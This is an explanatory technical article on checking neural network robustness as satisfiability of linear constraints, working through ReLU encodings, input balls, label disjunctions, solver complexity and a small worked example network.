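# Checking neural network robustness as satisfiability of linear constraints with conjunctions and disjunctions

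## What a robustness check asks and what satisfiability means

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove facts about a trained network for every input in some range, not only for the inputs someone has tried. They have mostly studied robustness, which means that a small change to an input does not change the network's answer. For the large family of networks that combine weighted sums with one very simple nonlinear unit, robustness can be checked exactly using a formula of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". The network is robust precisely when no values of the variables make the formula true. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the encoding of networks as constraints to work by Pulina and Tacchella in 2010. He credits Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, with first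 treating robustness as a constraint-solving problem.

A programmer can prove that a routine computes factorials because factorials have a mathematical definition. Nobody has such a definition for a picture of a cat, which is why people train networks to recognise cats. They check these networks for robustness rather than correctness because they can state precisely that the label should stay the same when the pixels change very slightly.

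### The classifier and the property

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers, without loops. Linear layers alternate with layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant to each sum. Each ReLU then takes one of the resulting values, z, and outputs max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit is active and passes z on unchanged; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Training fixes the weights and constants, so they are known numbers during verification.

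A classifier's last linear layer outputs one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. Many classifiers then apply softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities but keeps them in the same order. The top label therefore stays the same, so a verifier can leave softmax out.

In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues reported that image classifiers with high accuracy mislabel images that differ from correctly labelled ones by a tiny, carefully chosen amount. Such an input is called an adversarial example. Verification methods usually measure the difference by the L-infinity distance, which is the largest difference in any single coordinate. The inputs within L-infinity distance ε of a given input x₀ are called a "ball", but they form a box, because each coordinate can change by up to ε independently of the others. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*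 (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 39 verification methods, also describes the L1 distance, which adds up the changes in all coordinates, and the L2 distance, which is the Euclidean distance.

Bastani and colleagues call a network locally robust at x₀ for a given ε if every input in the box gets the same label as x₀. They define the network's pointwise robustness ρ at x₀ as the distance from x₀ to the nearest input with another label (strictly, the infimum of the values of ε for which local robustness fails). If ρ = 0.3, the network is locally robust at x₀ for ε = 0.2 but not for ε = 0.4.

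Both definitions concern one input at a time, so a network can be robust around one photograph but not around another. Robustness at x₀ also does not mean that the network labels x₀ correctly. Meng and colleagues point out that a check with a negligible ε provides little information about real robustness, while a large ε allows images so different from the original that a new label would be reasonable.

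### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. Projected gradient descent (PGD), one of the standard attacks, starts at some point in the box, moves step by step in the direction that increases the network's error, and brings the point back whenever it leaves the box. Finding an adversarial example proves that the network is not robust in the box, since anyone can run the network on that point and check the label. A failed attack does not prove robustness, because it only tests the points along the search path.

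A strong attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *SoundnessBench* by planting adversarial examples in networks. They trained 26 small networks, with inputs of 10 to 75 numbers, to give the wrong label at ten chosen points per network, each within ε of an original input, and to withstand attacks otherwise. They then ran PGD with 1,000 random restarts and 5,000 steps, and also AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. Of the 260 planted points, 206 counted as hidden, meaning that the attacks found no adversarial example in the box although it contained one. The attacks also found none around the ten ordinary inputs per network that had nothing planted nearby, so the two groups could not be told apart from the attack results alone.

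The planted points are hard to hit because they sit in very thin pockets. In two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues estimated the distance from a planted point to the nearest input that gets the correct label. It averaged 0.00026 for a network with ε = 0.5 and 0.00073 for one with ε = 0.2. These networks were unusual because their makers trained them to hide something, so we can't use these figures to estimate how common such pockets are elsewhere. But even one such case is enough to show that an attack's failure to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

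A common way to make a network more robust is to generate adversarial examples with an attack, add them to the training data, and retrain. The improvement is often measured with the same attack, which can also be misleading. Bastani and colleagues tried this on a classifier of handwritten digits, using an attack based on the optimisation method L-BFGS. The retrained network had overfitted to the attack, so it looked more robust when they measured it with L-BFGS but not when they measured it with their own constraint-based method.

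Trying every input does not work either, because the box holds infinitely many points over the real numbers. Stored images have whole-number pixel values, which makes the set finite but still far too large to enumerate. A digit from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Bastani and colleagues set ε to 20 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255, so each pixel can take at least 21 values, and the box holds more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ images. A proof therefore has to cover the whole box at once.

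### Constraints and satisfiability

A linear constraint is an equality or inequality between a weighted sum of variables and a constant, such as x + y ≤ 3. A conjunction joins constraints with "and" (written ∧) and holds when all its parts hold. A disjunction joins them with "or" (written ∨) and holds when at least one part holds. A formula of this kind is satisfiable if some assignment of real numbers to its variables makes it true, and unsatisfiable if no assignment does. Take two variables and the conjunction

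x ≥ 1 ∧ y ≥ 1 ∧ x + y ≤ 3.

The formula is satisfiable, for example by x = 1, y = 1. Its solutions fill a triangle with corners (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). Adding the constraint x − y ≥ 2 makes the formula unsatisfiable. We can prove this without checking infinitely many points one by one. Adding x − y ≥ 2 to twice the constraint y ≥ 1 gives x + y ≥ 4, which contradicts x + y ≤ 3.

Suppose instead that the added constraint is a disjunction:

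x − y ≥ 2 ∨ y − x ≥ 1.

The left side is still impossible, but the right side holds at exactly one point of the triangle, the corner (1, 2). So the formula is satisfiable, though random sampling of the triangle would almost never find that point. The reliable method is to check each side of the "or" separately, here refuting the left and solving the right.

### From "every input" to "no solution"

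Local robustness is a claim about every input in the box, whereas satisfiability is about the existence of a single assignment. Negation connects the two. The claim "every allowed input gets the label of x₀" is false exactly when some allowed input gets another label. Write that second statement as a formula:

(x lies within ε of x₀) ∧ (the network gives x a different label from x₀).

The network is locally robust at x₀ exactly when this formula is unsatisfiable. If the formula has a solution, the values of x in that solution are a counterexample to robustness, called an adversarial example. Proving that no solution exists proves robustness for the whole box.

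Albarghouthi illustrates the step with a trivial "network" that returns its input unchanged. The allowed inputs lie within 0.1 of 1, and the property is that the output is at least 1. The negated property is 0.9 ≤ x ≤ 1.1 ∧ x < 1. One solution is x = 0.99, which is a counterexample, so the original property is false. The same step works for any property that requires every input meeting one condition to produce an output meeting another, which is the general form that *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) sets out.

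For a ReLU network, the second half of the formula needs no approximation, because max(0, z) is a choice between two linear cases. The formula also determines ρ, the value of ε above which it is satisfiable. A program that can decide whether the formula is satisfiable can therefore approximate ρ by trying larger and smaller values of ε.

Under the standard convention, "unsatisfiable" is the desired result. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, specifications in this annual competition for verification tools describe a counterexample, so a tool proves a property by showing that its specification is unsatisfiable. The competition's specification language is VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give a small sample query in which pairs of inequalities fix ten inputs at 0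 and a last line asserts that score Y0 is at most score Y1. If each pair instead let its input range from −0.1 to 0.1, the query would be a robustness check for two labels. It would test whether any change of at most 0.1 per coordinate can make label 1's score at least as high as label 0's.

### How hard the question is, and who answers it

A "satisfiable" answer is easier to check than an "unsatisfiable" one because a single input that violates the property is enough to prove it. When VNN-COMP tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation and run the network on its counterexample to test the result.

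NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. "Is there a counterexample?" is in NP and "Is the network robust?" is in coNP, with the counterexample as the certificate in both cases. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one would yield one for all of them. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete.

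Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the classic NP-complete problem, is the problem of deciding whether a formula has a solution when its variables can only be true or false. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends this to formulas containing statements from a mathematical theory, such as the linear inequalities over real numbers in robustness formulas. Programs that solve these problems are called SAT solvers and SMT solvers. SMT with linear real arithmetic is also NP-complete, but Albarghouthi notes that it can be solved in polynomial time when the formula has no disjunctions.

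Linear programming can handle constraints that contain no disjunctions. A linear program (LP) finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function under a conjunction of linear constraints. On the triangle above, for instance, the largest value of x − y is 1, at the corner (2, 1), which also shows that x − y ≥ 2 is impossible there.

A verifier is a program that answers robustness questions about neural networks. It can return a proof of robustness or a counterexample, but *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists a third verdict, "inconclusive". A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer. The makers of the tool PyRAT use "complete" in this sense in their entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP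 2025)*. Meng and colleagues define a complete verifier a little differently, as one that never rejects a robust network.

A verifier can be sound, complete and reasonably fast if the network is small enough. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) applies the SMT-based verifier Marabou to anomaly classifiers with a single layer of ten ReLUs, and the result is always conclusive. Meng and colleagues observe that on larger networks developers usually have to give up one of these three properties, and that most recent tools give up completeness. An "inconclusive" result from such a tool is not evidence against the network, because the box may or may not contain an adversarial example.

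## Writing the network as linear constraints

A robustness formula has one part about the allowed inputs and one about the network. Bastani and colleagues build the network part layer by layer. They introduce a variable for every number the network computes, and for each unit they add a constraint that ties its output to its inputs. Joining these constraints with "and" gives the formula for the network.

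### Linear and convolutional layers

For each unit in a linear layer, a single equality is enough:

z = w₁·x₁ + … + wₙ·xₙ + b.

The constraint is linear because the weights w₁, …, wₙ and the constant b are known numbers, and only z and the x's are variables.

In a convolutional layer, each unit reads a small patch of the layer before it, and the same weights apply at every position. Bastani and colleagues don't write this case out, and only remark that it works like a fully connected layer. Take four inputs and a pair of weights that slides over neighbouring inputs, an arrangement that Albarghouthi uses to introduce convolution. The layer becomes three equalities:

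z₁ = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + b
z₂ = w₁·x₂ + w₂·x₃ + b
z₃ = w₁·x₃ + w₂·x₄ + b

Several other standard components need only equalities. Average pooling takes the mean of a patch, and a residual connection adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. During training, batch normalisation rescales values using statistics of the current batch of examples, but after training it only multiplies each value by one constant and adds another.

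### ReLUs and other units with straight pieces

For a ReLU with input z and output h, Bastani and colleagues use a disjunction of the inactive and the active case:

(z ≤ 0 ∧ h = 0) ∨ (z ≥ 0 ∧ h = z).

The two cases overlap at z = 0, where both give h = 0. Writing z < 0 in the inactive case, as Bastani and colleagues do in one passage, therefore leaves the solutions unchanged.

Albarghouthi prefers a pair of if-then statements:

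(z > 0 ⇒ h = z) ∧ (z ≤ 0 ⇒ h = 0).

Each implication is still a disjunction, because "if P then Q" holds exactly when P is false or Q is true.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, take another route and treat ReLU as a basic relation between two variables, on the same footing as ≤ or =. One variable of the pair connects the unit to the layer before it, and the other connects it to the layer after it. The whole network then becomes a plain conjunction. The choice between the two cases has not gone away, however. It has moved out of the formula and into the solver, which now needs special rules for the new relation. (Integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable that can only be 0 or 1.)

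Albarghouthi gives a recipe for encoding any piecewise-linear unit, not just the ReLU. The inputs of such a unit divide into finitely many regions that linear constraints can describe, and the output is linear within each region. The encoding has one case for each region.

| Unit | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 | (z ≤ 0 ∧ h = 0.1·z) ∨ (z ≥ 0 ∧ h = z) |
| Absolute value | (z ≤ 0 ∧ h = −z) ∨ (z ≥ 0 ∧ h = z) |
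| Maximum of two values | (z₁ ≥ z₂ ∧ h = z₁) ∨ (z₂ ≥ z₁ ∧ h = z₂) |
| Clipping to the range 0 to 1 | (z ≤ 0 ∧ h = 0) ∨ (0 ≤ z ≤ 1 ∧ h = z) ∨ (z ≥ 1 ∧ h = 1) |
| Sign | (z < 0 ∧ h = −1) ∨ (z ≥ 0 ∧ h = 1) |

Max pooling replaces a patch of values with the largest one, so a patch of four values needs four cases. The sign function jumps from −1 to 1 at z = 0, so its first case needs the strict inequality z < 0. With z ≤ 0, the formula would accept both −1 and 1 as outputs at z = 0, although the unit outputs only 1 there. Sign units are used in binarised networks, which restrict weights or unit outputs to −1 and 1 to save memory and energy. One of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe consists of traffic-sign classifiers of this type.

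Two formulas with the same solutions can take very different amounts of time to solve. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, write the maximum of two values with two extra variables, a₁ and a₂:

h − z₁ = a₁ ∧ a₁ ≥ 0 ∧ h − z₂ = a₂ ∧ a₂ ≥ 0 ∧ (a₁ ≤ 0 ∨ a₂ ≤ 0).

The conjunction before the bracket makes h at least as large as both values, and the bracket makes it equal to one of them. This formula is longer than the version in the table, but when the solver tries a case, it only has to tighten the bound on one variable. With the shorter version, it would have to add an equation and rebuild its internal tables. Wu and colleagues report that handling cases as bound changes cut the running time of Marabou's linear-programming engine by more than half.

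### Why the formula matches the network

One part is still missing, the label. To state that the network gives the label ℓ, Bastani and colleagues require that the score of ℓ be at least as high as every other score, which takes one linear inequality per rival label. Call the complete formula C(x, ℓ). Their Theorem 1 is the following:

For any input x and any label ℓ, the network gives x the label ℓ exactly when C(x, ℓ) is satisfiable.

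They state it without a proof, but a short one is available. Fix the input x, so that the input variables have known values. Now suppose that the constraints up to some layer leave exactly one possible value for each variable in that layer, namely the value that the network computes. If the next layer is linear, each equality determines one new variable, and the result is again what the network computes. If the next layer consists of ReLUs, there are three possibilities for each of them:

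- If z is negative, the active case is impossible, so h = 0.
- If z is positive, the inactive case is impossible, so h = z.
- If z is 0, both cases give h = 0.

Either way, the next layer also has exactly one possible set of values, and the same argument applies to each later layer, up to the scores. So for each x the layer constraints have exactly one solution, which consists of all the values the network computes on x. This solution also satisfies the inequalities for the label exactly when ℓ has the top score.

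The theorem fails if two labels tie for the top score, because C(x, ℓ) is then satisfiable for both of them, while the classifier reports only one. Albarghouthi assumes that there are no ties.

In a robustness check, the input x is also a variable, so the solutions of the layer constraints correspond exactly to the network's possible runs, one for each input. If some runs were missing, a solver could find the formula unsatisfiable even though one of them was an adversarial example. With extra solutions that match no run, the solver could report a counterexample that the network handles correctly. Albarghouthi calls an encoding sound if it misses no runs and complete if it adds none, and both properties hold for piecewise-linear networks.

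### How long the formula gets

The formula grows linearly with the size of the network. Each linear unit adds one equality with one term per incoming connection, and each ReLU adds one disjunction of fixed length. Katz and colleagues worked with networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and, according to Ladner and colleagues, about 13,000 parameters. The formula for one of them therefore has 300 disjunctions and about 13,000 numbers in its equalities, which fit in a small file.

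The formula for a convolutional layer is large relative to the layer's parameter count because it repeats the shared weights at every position. Its size still grows linearly with the number of connections.

### The example network

The example network has one input x, two ReLUs and two labels, A and B. It computes

z₁ = x + 1 and z₂ = x − 1,
h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂),
A = 1 + 2·h₁ and B = 7·h₂,

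where A and B also stand for the scores of the two labels. The reference input is x₀ = 0. There z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. The scores are A = 3 and B = 0, and the network answers A.

The full formula for the layers is

z₁ = x + 1 ∧ z₂ = x − 1
∧ ((z₁ ≤ 0 ∧ h₁ = 0) ∨ (z₁ ≥ 0 ∧ h₁ = z₁))
∧ ((z₂ ≤ 0 ∧ h₂ = 0) ∨ (z₂ ≥ 0 ∧ h₂ = z₂))
∧ A = 1 + 2·h₁ ∧ B = 7·h₂.

Adding A ≥ B gives the formula for label A, and adding B ≥ A gives the formula for label B. We can check Theorem 1 at x = 3, where the equalities give z₁ = 4 and z₂ = 2. Both are positive, so h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 2, and the scores are A = 9 and B = 14. No other values satisfy the layer constraints at this point, so the formula for label B is satisfiable and the formula for label A is not. This matches the label the network assigns.

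With so few units, we can also work out the network's behaviour at every input. The first ReLU switches on at x = −1 and the second at x = 1, so we consider three ranges of x. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the score of its rival, here A − B.

| Range of x | First ReLU | Second ReLU | A | B | Margin A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1 | inactive | inactive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
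| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | active | inactive | 2x + 3 | 0 | 2x + 3 |
| x ≥ 1 | active | active | 2x + 3 | 7x − 7 | 10 − 5x |

Two ReLUs allow four combinations of active and inactive, but the fourth would need x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1 at the same time. The margin is 1 at the far left, rises to 5 at x = 1, and then falls until it reaches 0 at x = 2. To the right of 2 it is negative and the network answers B. To the left of 2 the answer is always A. The distance from x₀ = 0 to the nearest inputs with another label is therefore 2, so ρ = 2. (At x = 2 itself both scores are 7. This is the network's only tie.)

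An attack that follows the slope of the margin can fail even on this tiny network. At x = 0 the margin increases to the right, so an attack that lowers the margin moves left. Past x = −1 the margin is flat, so the slope no longer gives a direction to move. If ε = 3, the inputs between 2 and 3 are all adversarial examples, but an attack that starts at x₀ finds none of them.

### Functions with no straight pieces

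Linear constraints joined by "and" and "or" can only describe shapes made of finitely many flat-sided pieces, so a unit has an exact encoding only if its graph is such a shape. Several common units have no exact encoding for this reason. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and has no straight segments. The function tanh has the same shape but rises from −1 to 1. Softmax combines exponentials with a division. It causes no difficulty as the last step of a classifier, but some networks also use it in the middle of the computation, where its exact values matter.

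Attention, the central operation of transformer networks, is such a case. It computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is a constant and Q, K and V are matrices that the network computes from its input. Both QKᵀ and the product of the softmax with V multiply variables by other variables, while a linear constraint only allows multiplication by constants. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts attention with the ReLU, a function of one variable with two straight pieces, and concludes that tight verification of attention at scale remains substantially more complex.

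One response is to use a richer theory than linear arithmetic. Real arithmetic with multiplication is decidable, meaning that some algorithm answers every question in it correctly after finitely many steps. But we don't know whether it stays decidable when we add the exponential function. The logician Alfred Tarski posed this question, and it has been open since the 1950s.

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) considers networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. It proves that an algorithm that always decides verification queries for these networks exists if and only if Tarski's theory is decidable. Tarski's theory can express the sigmoid, because y = σ(z) holds exactly when y·(e^z + 1) = e^z, so a procedure that decides the theory would also decide queries about sigmoid networks. For the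 converse, the paper translates Tarski's formulas into network queries.

This is less of a problem in practice than it sounds. The result covers the whole family of activation functions together, and *Verisig* (2018) proves that the problem is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the weights. The open question is also about exact answers. According to *Verisig*, the general problem becomes decidable if one relaxes all constraints by a small amount δ. Isac and colleagues note that, with some error tolerance, finding the range of a network's output is NP-complete for both sigmoids and ReLUs. A check with tolerance may reject a network whose margin comes very close to zero without reaching it, which few users would mind.

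### Approximating the curve

The other response is to keep linear constraints and enclose the curve in a region that they can describe. Albarghouthi, following a 2017 encoding by Ehlers, does this for the sigmoid with boxes. The sigmoid always increases, so between two inputs its output lies between the outputs at those two inputs. With cuts at −1, 0 and 1 this gives

(z ≤ −1 ⇒ 0 < h ≤ 0.27)
∧ (−1 < z ≤ 0 ⇒ 0.26 < h ≤ 0.5)
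∧ (0 < z ≤ 1 ⇒ 0.5 < h ≤ 0.74)
∧ (z > 1 ⇒ 0.73 < h < 1).

Upper limits need to be rounded up and lower limits down. Albarghouthi uses 0.26 and 0.73 as both upper and lower limits, so his formula, read literally, would exclude the true value σ(−1) ≈ 0.269, which could lead to a false proof.

With correct rounding, the formula allows every run of the network, plus others that never happen. The property therefore holds if the formula is unsatisfiable, but a solution may be spurious. Suppose z is at most 0.2 and we want to prove that the sigmoid's output is at most 0.6. This is true, since σ(0.2) is about 0.55, but the boxes allow an output of 0.7 at z = 0.2, so the solver finds a spurious counterexample. An additional cut at 0.2 lowers the limit there to 0.55, and the solver can then prove the property. More cuts always make the boxes tighter but add cases, and no finite number of cuts makes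 the encoding exact.

Current verifiers mostly bound each nonlinear unit above and below by linear functions rather than constants, then combine the bounds through the network. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that these bounds are exact at linear layers and valid but inexact at nonlinear ones. When the bounds are too loose to prove the property, a verifier can split a unit's input range and bound each part separately. Splitting a ReLU at 0 leaves two linear pieces, which can be bounded exactly. A sigmoid has no point that splits it into linear pieces, so GenBaB, from *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), allows splits at points other than 0. It also covers operations with several inputs, such as products.

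Marabou handles piecewise-linear and smooth functions differently. Its complete search procedure accepts ReLU, maximum, absolute value, leaky ReLU, sign, rounding and clipping. For sigmoid and tanh, Wu and colleagues added a mode that solves an approximate formula, checks the solution against the real function, and tightens the approximation if the solution is spurious. For softmax and products, version 2.0 has only bounds and relaxations. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), standard Marabou verified 28 of 72 robustness queries on digit classifiers with sigmoid, multiplication and softmax units, and a version with tighter relaxations verified 56.

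Tools still differ in which functions and architectures they support. Among the 2026 competition entries that Ladner and colleagues describe, the winner, α,β-CROWN, handles sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions and transformers, and third-place PyRAT handles sigmoid, softmax and transformers. Bright, a newer tool, supports only ReLU activations so far.

Some benchmark designers avoid the problem by changing what the verifier analyses. In one benchmark, a controller flies a simplified drone whose motion follows nonlinear equations. The designers trained a small ReLU network to approximate those equations, which leaves ReLUs as the only nonlinear units and makes an exact encoding possible. However, a proof then applies to the approximation, and it holds for the original equations only as far as the network matches them.

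The competition's image-classifying transformers are similarly simplified. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is linear after training. The two models classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and in the benchmark, each pixel can change by only 1/255 of its range. The largest ReLU image classifier in the same competition has 138 million parameters, though some of its test cases change only a single pixel.

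## Writing the property as linear constraints

The layer constraints have a solution for every input, so a solver that received nothing else would always report "satisfiable". A robustness check adds two short parts. One limits the inputs to the allowed changes, and the other holds only if the network gives a wrong answer. For the example network with ε = 7/4, the complete formula is

−7/4 ≤ x ≤ 7/4 ∧ (the layer constraints) ∧ B ≥ A.

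A solution would be an allowed input on which label B scores at least as high as label A. No such input exists, because the margin A − B stays positive until x = 2. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, and the network is locally robust at x₀ = 0 for ε = 7/4.

### The allowed inputs

The L-infinity ball takes two inequalities per input. Writing cᵢ for the i-th coordinate of x₀, they are

xᵢ ≥ cᵢ − ε ∧ xᵢ ≤ cᵢ + ε.

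An MNIST digit needs 1,568 of these bounds, two for each of its 784 pixels. They are the easiest constraints for a solver because each involves a single variable. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one can also clip the bounds to that range. A pixel with cᵢ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 then ranges from 0 to 0.15 instead of from −0.05 to 0.15.

The L1 ball requires |x₁ − c₁| + … + |xₙ − cₙ| ≤ ε. Without absolute values, this becomes one inequality for every combination of signs, which makes 2ⁿ inequalities. Auxiliary variables t₁, …, tₙ avoid the explosion:

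tᵢ ≥ xᵢ − cᵢ ∧ tᵢ ≥ cᵢ − xᵢ for every i, ∧ t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ ε.

Each tᵢ is at least as large as the change in input i, so the changes add up to at most ε. Conversely, for any x in the ball, we can set each tᵢ to exactly that change and satisfy every constraint. For a digit, this makes 1,569 inequalities and no disjunctions. This only works for an upper bound. To require that the changes add up to at least ε, we would have to stop each tᵢ from exceeding the change in input i, which needs the two-case encoding of the absolute value.

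The L2 ball requires (x₁ − c₁)² + … + (xₙ − cₙ)² ≤ ε², which squares the variables. With two or more inputs its boundary is curved, and finitely many linear inequalities can only produce flat faces. Some optimisation programs accept quadratic constraints. With linear constraints alone, we can check the L1 ball and the L-infinity box of the same ε instead. The L2 ball lies inside the box, so a proof of robustness for the box also covers the L2 ball. It contains the L1 ball, so a counterexample in the L1 ball is also one for the L2 ball. But the box is much larger than the L1 ball. For a digit image with 784 pixels, a corner of the box is at L2 distance √784·ε = 28·ε from the centre, so a network can easily be robust in the L2 ball and fail in the box.

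Boxes can also represent changes that have little to do with ε. In a sentence-classification benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, the designers altered each sentence without changing its meaning, converted every variant to 30 numbers, and took the smallest box around the variants. The box also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample in it may not be a real sentence.

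Another benchmark in the competition uses slanted digits. The slanted versions of an image don't form a box in pixel space, so the designers put a second network in front of the classifier to generate them. The box now limits the generator's inputs, and verifying the combined network is again an ordinary verification problem. A proof then covers the images that this generator can produce.

### The wrong label

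A classifier with L labels gives the correct answer when the correct label's score s beats every rival's score, which is a conjunction of L − 1 inequalities. Negating it turns the "and" into an "or":

s₁ ≥ s ∨ s₂ ≥ s ∨ … ∨ s_{L−1} ≥ s,

where s₁, …, s_{L−1} are the rivals' scores. A rival does not have to beat the other rivals too. If it reaches the correct label's score, the correct label has already lost its lead.

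We can split this disjunction into L − 1 separate queries, each containing the input constraints, the whole network and one of the inequalities. The original formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the queries is. A classifier with ten labels needs nine queries, and the competition's TinyImageNet classifier, with 200 labels, needs 199. A solver can stop early if it finds a counterexample, but to prove robustness it must show that every query is unsatisfiable.

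The label disjunction adds little work compared with the disjunctions inside the network. The formula joins the ReLU disjunctions with "and", so a solution has to satisfy one case of every ReLU, and m ReLUs allow up to 2ᵐ combinations. The label disjunction occurs only once, so it multiplies that number by the number of rival labels. With nine rivals there are at most 9·2ᵐ combinations, while nine additional ReLUs would raise the maximum to 512·2ᵐ.

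Bastani and colleagues use the same split to define pointwise robustness with several labels. For each label other than x₀'s, they take the distance from x₀ to the nearest input with that label, and ρ is the smallest of these distances. In their experiments, they save time by searching only for inputs with the label that scores second-highest at x₀. This can overestimate ρ, because the nearest adversarial example may have a different label.

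Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* explains that the query formats of neural network verifiers often have no disjunction, so the user may have to split one property into many queries. The Vehicle tool generates these queries from a readable specification and combines the results into a verdict on the original property.

### Ties and strict inequalities

The query for the example network contains B ≥ A, so a tie counts as a violation. If we count a tie as label A instead, the negated property becomes B > A. At ε = 2, the network fails the check with B ≥ A and passes with B > A, because the tie at x = 2 satisfies only the first constraint. The choice makes no difference for ε = 7/4 or ε = 3.

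Linear programming allows ≤, ≥ and =, but not strict inequalities such as B > A. Katz and colleagues restrict their formulas similarly, and mention that extended versions of the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs, can handle strict inequalities. The solver can also compute the largest possible value of B − A. B can win outright if this value is positive, and can at best tie with A if it is exactly 0. A cruder option is to replace B > A with B ≥ A + 0.001, which misses any counterexample where B wins by less than 0.001.

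### Finding the distance ρ

So far ε was a fixed number. We can also make it a variable, because x ≤ x₀ + ε is linear in x and ε together, and look for the smallest ε for which the formula has a solution. In the example, label B can only catch up when both ReLUs are active. There the constraints reduce to

x ≥ 1 ∧ 10 − 5x ≤ 0 ∧ −ε ≤ x ≤ ε.

The middle inequality gives x ≥ 2, so the smallest possible ε is 2, which is ρ.

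Bisection gets close to ρ with a solver that only decides satisfiability. It relies on the fact that a counterexample for one ε is also a counterexample for every larger ε. Suppose we know that the example network is robust for ε = 0 and not for ε = 3. We try the midpoint and keep the half that still contains ρ:

| ε | Result | ρ lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | unsatisfiable | 1.5 and 3 |
| 2.25 | satisfiable | 1.5 and 2.25 |
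| 1.875 | unsatisfiable | 1.875 and 2.25 |
| 2.0625 | satisfiable | 1.875 and 2.0625 |

Each query halves the interval, so on the pixel scale of 0 to 255, eight queries are enough to locate ρ to within one step. Counterexamples can speed up the search. If the solver returns x = 2.1 for ε = 2.25, then ρ is at most 2.1. A verifier that sometimes returns no verdict can still provide a lower bound from the largest ε for which it proved robustness and an upper bound from its nearest counterexample, though the gap between them may stay wide.

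### A rule for aircraft advisories

The same method can check properties other than robustness. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers about the aircraft and an intruder, and compute a score for each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and four turns. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved, among other rules, that the system never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close enough and on a collision course.

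The inputs for this rule again form a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each of the five numbers. Let Y₀ be the score for "clear of conflict". The rule fails when Y₀ is the lowest score:

Y₀ ≤ Y₁ ∧ Y₀ ≤ Y₂ ∧ Y₀ ≤ Y₃ ∧ Y₀ ≤ Y₄.

This is a plain conjunction, so one query is enough. They also proved that the system always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. This property fails when any of the four turns scores at least as low as Y₀. That condition is a disjunction of four inequalities, so it takes four queries.

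### Monotonicity

A network is monotone in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. Databases, for example, use networks to estimate how many records a search will return, and a wider search should not get a lower estimate. One run of the network cannot violate monotonicity, because it takes two runs to see the output fall. The formula therefore contains the network twice, with separate variables for each copy. For the score A in the example network, the query is

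x ≤ x′ ∧ (layer constraints for x and A) ∧ (layer constraints for x′ and A′) ∧ A > A′.

The query is unsatisfiable because if x ≤ x′, then z₁ ≤ z₁′, and a ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so h₁ ≤ h₁′ and A ≤ A′. The margin A − B is not monotone, since it falls from 5 at x = 1 to 0 at x′ = 2, and these two inputs satisfy the corresponding query. In a network with more inputs, one adds equalities that keep the other inputs the same in both copies.

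The inequality must be strict here, because x = x′ would trivially satisfy A ≥ A′. The second copy also doubles the number of ReLU disjunctions, from 300 to 600 for an ACAS Xu network. A verifier also has to track how the copies are related. If x and x′ both range from 0 to 3, then A and A′ both range from 3 to 9, and these ranges alone don't rule out A > A′.

The same construction covers global robustness, which concerns all pairs of nearby inputs rather than only inputs near one x₀. It can also compare two networks, such as an original and a version with less precise weights.

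### Output limits that depend on the input

Sometimes the permitted output changes with the input. Suppose we want to replace the score A by the simpler function x + 2.5 for inputs between −2 and 0, and need to know that the error is at most 0.5. The negated property is

−2 ≤ x ≤ 0 ∧ (layer constraints) ∧ (A < x + 2 ∨ A > x + 3).

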